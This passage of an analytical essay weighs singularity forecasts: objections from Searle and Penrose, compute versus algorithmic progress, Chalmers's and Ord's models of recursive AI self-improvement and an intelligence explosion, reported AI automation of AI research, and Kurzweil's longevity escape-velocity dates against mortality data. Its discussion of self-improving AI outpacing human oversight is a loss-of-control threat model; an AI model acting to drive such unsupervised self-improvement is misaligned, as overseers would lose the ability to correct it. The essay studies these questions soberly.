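Two older objections apply no matter how fast neuroscience advances. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. The man follows the rules and produces answers that seem perfect to a Chinese speaker outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Kurzweil complained on Edge that Searle assumes his conclusion, and others have replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

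The third premise hardly depends on whether Searle is right. He stipulates that the answers in his example are perfect, so the example places no limit on performance. A machine without understanding in his sense could still design chips or put people out of work. His objection is about whether the machine has a mind, which matters a great deal to people who hope to become machines themselves.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that there is a limit to what computers can do. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements, so their thinking cannot be a computation. He suggested that it depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and linked these processes to consciousness.

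If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer will match a mathematician at everything, so human-level AI on such machines is impossible. But Gödel's theorem supports him only if mathematicians know that their own reasoning is consistent, which is hard to establish about anyone. Kurzweil replies that nobody has shown that microtubules perform quantum computation, and that engineers could build quantum machines if they did. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* repeats this reply. The second point is incomplete because ordinary computers can, given enough time, compute anything that standard quantum computers can, so Penrose's argument depends on physics that nobody has yet discovered.

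### Learning instead of copying

Machine learning produced the systems that revived expectations of human-level AI. A large language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers set at random. The training program shows it a huge amount of text, has it predict each next word, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can translate, write programs and answer questions. Engineers then train it on human judgements and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

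Neuroscience contributed to this, mostly long ago. Artificial neurons are based on a 1943 simplified model of the real cell, and experiments on the visual cortex around 1960 inspired a successful design for recognising images. Detailed brain scans contributed almost nothing. The standard method for adjusting the numbers, backpropagation, has no agreed counterpart in the brain. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017.

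The brake has meanwhile slowed neuroscience about as Allen and Greaves predicted. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of a circuit of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Biologists have mapped its connections but still can't fully explain how even small parts of it work. Engineers avoided this difficulty by accepting machines that they don't understand either. Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even experts typically don't know which patterns a learning system has found.

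Allen and Greaves were largely right about the brain but wrong that software had to wait for an understanding of it. They said the best medical programs could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a great sense of balance. *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a forum discussion from the same month, took up this example. Language models now routinely draw such inferences. Allen and Greaves could still be right in their conclusion, which was only that human-level AI would not exist by 2045.

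Kurzweil's genome argument has held up better than his forecast about scanning. A short program can define and train a language model, while the trained network can fill trillions of bytes, nearly all of them learned. He and Moravec saw the same combination of compact design and vast learned content in the brain. This is an analogy, but it shows that a complicated mind-like system doesn't need an equally complicated blueprint.

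Moravec came closest to describing the method. He wrote in 1998 that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process large training sets and copy the results into many smaller machines. This separates the computation needed to train a machine from the computation needed to run it, a distinction that estimates of the brain's speed leave out. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ calculations per second does about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, or twenty times as many. A computer as fast as the brain would have needed about 600 years to train GPT-4.

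### Computing power against better algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compares how much computing power and better algorithms contributed to this progress. It draws on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. The paper estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given score about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Over the whole period, growth in computing power still contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

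By their estimate, better algorithms halve the computing requirement every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2.8 each year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has itself grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, computing power therefore accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the combined growth and algorithms for 40 per cent, though the margin of error puts the algorithms' share anywhere from 25 to 50 per cent. Higher spending drove about three-quarters of the growth in computing power, so falling hardware prices, the trend on which Kurzweil built his forecast, contributed only about 15 per cent of the total.

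Gains from algorithms depend partly on computing power, though these shares treat the two as separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues assumed that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, so a researcher with a 2012 budget would have gained little from it. Researchers also need computers to find better algorithms, because they do so largely by running experiments.

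This makes the case for computing power stronger than it would be on the 60 per cent figure alone. Moravec said in 1998 that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster machines. He blamed the slow progress of the 1970s and 1980s on computers that stayed at about a million instructions per second, because laboratories used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. But neither study covers the later methods that train models to reason through problems step by step, so the division may have changed since 2023.

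### Whether Kurzweil was right

Kurzweil was right that cheaper computing drives progress in AI over several decades. By his later figures, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would have cost more than $1 trillion at 2005 prices, and no company would have paid for it. Many critics in 2005 were wrong to treat hardware as a side issue.

He was wrong about much of what would happen in between. He expected brain scans to supply the methods, but they supplied very little. In his defence, language models do learn from human intelligence, through the text people have written. He also wrote in his reply to Allen that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into the brain. But he presented that as a reason to expect brain research to speed AI up, and the later acceleration did not depend on such research.

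Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level machines was partly a matter of luck. On his curve, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023, six years before that date. Had he used his detailed figure of 10¹⁹, the same curve would have given about 2032, three years after it. At the measured rate of improvement, $1,000 will not buy even 10¹⁶ until the early or middle 2030s. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, it will come before the cheap hardware that was supposed to make it possible, because a few companies spent enough to do without it.

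He was right for partly wrong reasons. He picked out the resource that mattered most, but he based his threshold on the brain's speed, which has no clear connection to how much computing it takes to learn. The third premise is more believable now than in 2005, if "enough computing power" includes the power to train a system and to search for better algorithms. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much computing power that requires.

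## From human-level machines to superintelligence

The fourth premise of the forecast is that human-level AI soon leads to superintelligence. The standard argument for it comes from Good's 1965 paper. His intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual task, including designing machines. This leaves open how engineers would get from a machine that matches people to one that surpasses them, and why each machine should be substantially better than the last.

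The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, tried to fill both gaps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence, which he suggests might be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

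1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much less specific about time than Vinge or Kurzweil.

### What "absent defeaters" excludes

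A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters such as nuclear war, shortages of energy or money, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might conclude that creating successors was not in their interests.

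The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and criticized it in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He took "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", and complained that Chalmers would not define his three kinds of AI. The published paper does define them. It also limits defeaters to things that stop someone from using an ability, so the argument fails if machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, because a missing ability is not a defeater.

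The limit is less clear for resources, because Chalmers admits that a shortage could either prevent a machine from using its ability or show that it never had the ability. He could therefore say that his conclusion was still true even if a lack of chips halted an intelligence explosion and no superintelligence ever appeared. His argument is about what people and machines would be able to do, and gives no probability that they will do it.

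### Reaching and passing human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second argument is weaker if evolution needed extraordinary luck.

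In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most detailed critique of the argument, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of discussion that machines may approach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea. His objections concern how fast and how far intelligence would grow afterwards.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

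Large language models come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010. But the method may not keep working past human level. Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much recent progress relied on training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Progress could stall in fields without such checks.

### Whether each machine can design a better one

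Good's reasoning supports the third premise. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it should also be better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the second is more intelligent than the first, and it can design a more intelligent machine in turn.

Chalmers saw that this works only if the improvements do not shrink, so he assumes a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The table shows how much depends on this assumption.

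| Gain in each generation | Generations needed to reach 100 times the starting intelligence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent every time | 49 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on | more than 10¹⁹ |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 per cent and so on | never; the total gain stays below 22 per cent |

In the middle row, intelligence grows without limit, but too slowly to matter. In the first row, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations, which would take about fifty years at one generation a year.

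Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These replies are convincing. The example shows only that a small advantage can matter a great deal once, but the thesis concerns dozens of steps in a row.

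Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. In medicine, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad attributes this decline to the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines would not remove it. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

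Thorstad uses the same evidence against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, on the grounds that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But the effort had not been constant, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

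Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

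The chess result depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of a player's strength. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Neither scale is the correct one, which weakens Thorstad's evidence and the proportionality thesis equally, since a 10 per cent increase in intelligence has no definite meaning without a chosen scale.

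Chalmers offers a way to make the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires only an ability that machines can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, and a link between it and other abilities that people care about. Machines that program well might create machines that program even better, and reasoning might improve along with programming. If the link failed, machines would become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at science or politics.

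### Bottlenecks and the burden of proof

Thorstad's remaining objections mostly concern the words "soon after". Some limits take time to get around, however clever the designer is. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows, which is Jones's weakest-link argument applied to software. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

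Chalmers had already answered part of this. He argued that physics limits intelligence but that human brains are probably nowhere near the limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it. That is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but it does not show that machines would reach it quickly.

Finally, Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that advocates have offered very little. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's version of the premise, in which superintelligence would probably emerge within minutes, days, months or a few years of human-level AI. It is weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades. By Thorstad's own calculation, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, so Chalmers does not need hyperbolic growth. But he still needs exponential growth to last for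 many generations, and the Turing example is not enough to show that it would.

### Solomonoff's four years

Machines could also speed up research by running faster, without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he expected self-improving machines to be a milestone on the way to machines far more capable than a person.

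In his example, as Ord presents it, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then machines take over. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they need only one year to produce the next. After that they need six months, then three, and the periods add up to a finite total:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time it takes | Time remaining until year 4 |
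|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3rd | 8 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 6.5 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 1.4 days | 1.4 days |
| 20th | about 1 million times | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

By the end of the fourth year, infinitely many doublings have taken place, so this is a mathematical singularity. The table also shows why it cannot happen, since nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes.

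A minimum time for each doubling prevents speed from becoming infinite, though growth may still be very fast. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five happen on schedule and the rest take a month each. Speed then reaches a million times its starting level after just over five years. If the minimum is a year, the same increase takes 21 years, compared with 40 years if people keep doing the research at the old pace.

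The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, and Thorstad's point about ideas applies to that assumption. The eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues measured covers about 21 doublings, so each one needed about 14 per cent more research than the last. At that rate, each doubling in Solomonoff's example would take 57 per cent as long as the one before, instead of 50 per cent, and the total time would rise from 4 years to about 4.7.

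The difficulty would have to double every time to cancel the effect of faster researchers, so the historical rate of decline in research productivity is not enough to stop this kind of explosion. This calculation assumes that only research labour matters, but chip-making also needs experiments and factories, which do not speed up just because researchers think faster. The time each step takes is a more serious obstacle.

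### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec put a similar idea into equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a constant factor, so that V = e^W. While a constant number of people do the research, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

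dW/dt = V = e^W

Starting from W = 0, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Knowledge (W) grows much more slowly than speed (V), reaching only about 14 when computers are a million times faster than at the start.

If human researchers would double machine speed every two years, t = 1 corresponds to about 2.9 years. Solomonoff's version takes four years because his machines get no faster until each doubling is complete, while Moravec's machines benefit from every small improvement immediately.

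Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the growth equation with an exponent above 1, the case that Kurzweil rejected. According to Ord, he also found that a singularity occurs even if the nth generation of machines is only n² times as fast as the first, which is slower than exponential growth. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations together take 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) has no limit, so no singularity occurs. That sum grows so slowly, though, that the millionth generation would arrive after about 29 years.

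Such models drew criticism early on. In the 1999 mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. Another contributor complained that the modelers were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

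### Diminishing returns in Ord's model

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, starts from the equation that economists use for such problems:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures an AI system's capability, k is a constant and r determines how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. As in Kurzweil's equation for knowledge, an exponent above 1 makes growth hyperbolic.

Charles Jones's growth theory adds diminishing returns. If L is the amount of research labour, then

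dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much. The exponent β is above zero and represents ideas becoming harder to find, which rules out even exponential growth if the number of researchers is fixed.

AI changes the result because it can supply the labour. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

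dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8, so growth is slower than exponential and the explosion doesn't last. The best reply to Thorstad's claim about ideas is therefore that they can keep getting harder to find while progress speeds up, if the number of artificial researchers grows fast enough.

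Ord notes that the model describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, not in intelligence, because A stands for efficiency. A company could have millions of artificial researchers, all no brighter than the first. Ord treats this as a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He thinks nobody has properly modelled that yet.

### Why the time around the loop matters

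The equation dA/dt = kA^r produces a singularity for every value of r above 1. Ord argues that a singularity looks this easy to get partly because the model is a differential equation, in which each tiny improvement immediately contributes to the next. In reality, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

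Suppose each new system adds the square of its predecessor's capability, so that capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. In the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each generation takes six months, capability reaches 3.3 million after two and a half years and keeps accelerating, but it is finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

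A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains in capability add up to an infinite total, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite, so they rule out a singularity even if every new system is astronomically better than the last. In Solomonoff's example, the generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite total, so a singularity occurs even if each system adds only the same fixed amount of capability.

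Ord thinks the Zeno condition is very unlikely to hold in practice. Each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum amount of time. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and a better way of training a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but repeating that without changing the model would soon stop producing gains.

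This is why he calls faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity "the default". Growth is faster than exponential whenever each cycle adds more than proportionately to capability, however long the cycle lasts, but a singularity also requires the cycle's length to shrink towards zero. He means that if AI grows faster than exponentially, it will normally do so without a singularity, not that AI will grow that fast by default.

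Ord describes a plausible course for such an explosion. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before, assuming each cycle still improves capability by a constant proportion. Eventually capability levels off.

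Machine intelligence might level off at the limit of intelligence itself, but it might also level off earlier, at the limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of superintelligence. Even without a singularity, people who worry about losing control would still have reason to worry, because if AI only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

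### Whether the loop is running

The fourth premise combines three claims that need different evidence: that AI will speed up AI research, that the speed-up will compound, and that the process will end in superintelligence.

AI certainly contributes to the research. Ord lists systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress, and the best-known figures come from the companies themselves.

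Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the measurement is not independent. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Those two findings are compatible because of the bottleneck Thorstad describes. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require eliminating half the work.

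OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

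The evidence that the speed-up compounds is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, and in those terms each improvement would still set off less than one further improvement of similar size. That could change as AI takes over more of the work, so the finding does not rule out a later intelligence explosion.

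Measurements over a short period can't settle whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Ord gives the example of a system whose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would remain finite at every date, even though the growth looks like the start of a singularity. Near the threshold, a small measurement error could reverse the forecast.

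No one has yet seen a process of this kind produce superintelligence, so the case for the last claim rests on extrapolation. A paper by more than twenty researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on in September 2026, cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. But machines that could do this would not necessarily be far more intelligent than the best human minds.

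The choice of measure also matters. The research group METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Ord points out that this length could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, because a system would only have to never fail at that kind of task. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The share of research that AI performs is a poor substitute for generation times, because a company could automate nearly all of its research tasks and still need months to train each new model.

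## The forecast of indefinitely long life

The fifth premise of the forecast is that technology will free humans from biology. Kurzweil expects this to begin with medicine. If treatments improve faster than bodies wear out, people alive today could live indefinitely. His own goal is not to die at all, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025).

He describes the route as a series of bridges, each keeping people alive until the next is ready. The Art Bell Archive's *January 15, 2005* (2025) summarizes a radio interview in which he named three: nutrition and supplements, then biotechnology, then nanotechnology that rebuilds the body molecule by molecule. At 65 he was taking more than 150 pills and supplements a day, according to The Week's *The forever man*.

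In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil*, an extract from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) dated the later bridges. He expected the drugs of the 2020s to keep many people alive into the 2030s, but not to cure ageing. Medical nanorobots would then destroy pathogens in the blood, adjust its levels of hormones, nutrients and oxygen, and take over the work of failing organs. By the end of the 2030s, they would largely overcome disease and ageing. A fourth bridge, backing up the mind, would follow in the 2040s. Mediafax's *Prima persoană care va trăi 1.000 de ani s-a născut deja* reports that he envisages several hundred billion nanobots in each body, and notes that no present technology comes close to this.

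Kurzweil expects such speed because he thinks medicine is becoming an information technology, so the law of accelerating returns should apply to it. Freethink's *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, another extract from the book, gives the example of sequencing a person's genome, which cost about $50 million in 2003 and as little as $399 in early 2023, a 125,000-fold fall. But sequencing is an input to medical research, and American life expectancy rose by only about two years between 2000 and 2024.

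### What escape velocity requires

Kurzweil's forecast depends on a threshold now usually called longevity escape velocity, which the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey described in *Escape Velocity* (2004). People reach it when their remaining life expectancy begins to grow, rather than shrink, as they age.

This differs from a rise in life expectancy at birth. Suppose that of every 100 babies, 20 die within days and the other 80 live to 75. Life expectancy at birth is 60. If doctors then save those 20 and they also live to 75, it rises to 75, but a 60-year-old still has 15 years left. Much of the early twentieth-century gain in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood and early adulthood.

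According to American figures in 24 Kanal's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a 60-year-old man can expect to live another 21.79 years, and a 61-year-old man another 21.04. His remaining life expectancy therefore falls by only nine months over the year, because he has survived that year's risk of dying. For it to stay level, the figure for 61-year-old men would have to rise by nine months during that year. Escape velocity requires a larger rise, and similar rises in every later year of his life.

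De Grey also expressed the condition in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death increases by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If the risk at every age fell by 10 per cent a year, a person's risk would stay roughly constant as they got older.

De Grey argued that the first treatments need not be very good. A 30 per cent increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients another 20 years, during which researchers could develop the next treatments. He calculated that if death rates fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends entirely on the assumption that death rates would keep falling indefinitely. In 2004 he thought that effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away and could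 take 100.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described 2019 in the present tense and wrote that the expected lifespan "has now substantially increased again, to over one hundred". This claim is about people in general, not just some of them. American life expectancy at birth was just under 79 in 2019. Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.6 years, according to *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 24 countries.

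A more generous reading is that people alive in 2019 would eventually live past 100 on average, thanks to later medicine. Kurzweil did think along those lines. The Washington Times (2009) reported a forecast that more than half of babies born at the time would reach 100, and he called that estimate "absurd" because he expected far longer lives. Nobody can check the prediction in this sense for decades. But the word "again" makes this reading less plausible, because it implies a comparison with earlier rises, which statisticians had measured in the ordinary way.

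His dates for escape velocity are easier to compare.

| Year of statement | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | By 2021 | 15 |
| 2013 | About 2028 | 15 |
| 2024, interview | By 2029 | 5 |
| 2024, book | Around 2030 | 6 |
| 2026 | By 2032 | 6 |

The first statement comes from a Scientific American article published the year after *The Singularity Is Near*, and the second from The Week. Ta Nea's *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026) quotes the 2024 interview, and The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* gives the latest date. Over twenty years, Kurzweil has moved the expected date back by eleven years. The date is now only six years away, so he has not simply repeated "fifteen years", but the one deadline that has passed was wrong.

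The 2024 book also limits the forecast to "the most diligent and informed people". This makes the claim harder to refute, because national statistics can't show whether a small group of health enthusiasts has reached escape velocity. Lack of access could also limit the benefits. Ta Nea points out that tuberculosis still kills more people in most years than any other infectious disease, although doctors have known for decades how to prevent and treat it. Kurzweil replies that mobile phones also began as luxuries and became cheap.

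### What the death records show

The next table converts measured gains in life expectancy into months per calendar year.

| Population | Measured from | Change | Gain per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Birth | About 77 in 2000 to 79.0 in 2024 | 1 month |
| Japanese women | Birth | 87.1 in 2015 to 87.6 in 2019 | 1.5 months |
| United States | Age 65 | 19.5 in 2023 to 19.7 in 2024 | 2.4 months |
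| Japan | Age 70–74 | 14.9 in 1990 to 18.6 in 2019 | 1.5 months |
| France | Age 70–74 | 14.4 in 1990 to 17.7 in 2019 | 1.4 months |

The figures at ages 70–74 are from *Living longer but in poor health*, a study of 33 industrialised countries. The recent American figures at age 65 are from *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026).

Recent American progress looks much faster when measured by life expectancy at birth. This was 77.5 years in 2022 (Tsai, 2024, *New Reports Confirm U.S. Life Expectancy Increased while Drug Overdose Deaths Decreased*) and rose by nine months a year over the next two years, largely because the country recovered from the pandemic and overdoses fell. The death rate dropped another 4.6 per cent in 2025, to a record low (Tsai, 2026, *Provisional Data*).

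Comparing death rates by age distinguishes this recovery from a change in ageing. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate for Americans aged 25–34 fell by 15.9 per cent, well above de Grey's threshold, but the rate fell by only 2.0 per cent at 65–74, 1.9 per cent at 75–84 and 3.2 per cent from 85 upwards. The rate at 75–84 was 2.4 times the rate at 65–74, so death rates rose by about 9 per cent with each year of age, close to de Grey's figure. A 2 per cent fall therefore offsets less than three months of ageing.

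Kurzweil estimates that people already get back about four months of life expectancy for each year they live, according to 24 Kanal, or about five, according to Business Today (2026). The measured gains at older ages are roughly half that. His estimate is closer to the measurements if it includes the three months that the 60-year-old man got back by surviving the year, but those months do not come from research and will not increase when research speeds up.

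### Olshansky's study and its critics

S. Jay Olshansky, an emeritus professor of epidemiology at the University of Illinois Chicago, calls longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography". In 2024 he and three colleagues published a study of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Australia, France, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. The article *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, on the longevity website Lifespan.io, describes the results and the reaction to them.

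Olshansky and colleagues defined "radical life extension" as a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, a rate that some demographers had expected to continue through this century. That is a modest standard compared with Kurzweil's, but average gains in the eight countries and Hong Kong that they studied fell short of it. Life expectancy there had risen by an average of 6.5 years since 1990, or 0.22 years per year, and gains had slowed in most of the countries.

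They also calculated that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3 per cent cut in death rates from all causes, and raising men's from 82 to 83 a 9.5 per cent cut. Further gains get harder because most deaths now occur in old age, when someone who survives one disease soon faces another. They estimated that, on average, a newborn girl has a 5.1 per cent chance of reaching 100 and a newborn boy 1.8 per cent.

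Some of the slowdown has causes other than a biological limit. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* found slower gains after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway, as progress against heart disease and cancer slowed and body weight kept rising. In the United States in 2014, life expectancy among the richest 1 per cent was 89 for women and 87 for men. Existing medicine and better living conditions could therefore add years for everyone else, though not indefinitely.

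Researchers who hope for much longer lives mostly accept the data, but they object that a record of treating one disease at a time cannot predict what will happen if medicine learns to slow or repair ageing itself. De Grey complained that the paper's title calls such breakthroughs "implausible" without giving any basis. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already born would live to 150. The study did not change Austad's mind, because both men had always agreed that he would need a breakthrough to win.

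Olshansky and colleagues concede that their limits are "not brick walls" and that treatments for ageing could move them. The critics are right that the study cannot rule out a breakthrough, but Kurzweil's forecast requires one within a few years, so it depends on how far the treatments have progressed.

### Treatments for ageing itself

Researchers can already extend the lives of animals. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. It also lists removing senescent cells, which are damaged cells that stop working and cause inflammation, as a way to extend life. Blagosklonny (2021) writes in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that restricted diets and the drug rapamycin postpone the diseases of old age in animals and raise their maximum lifespan.

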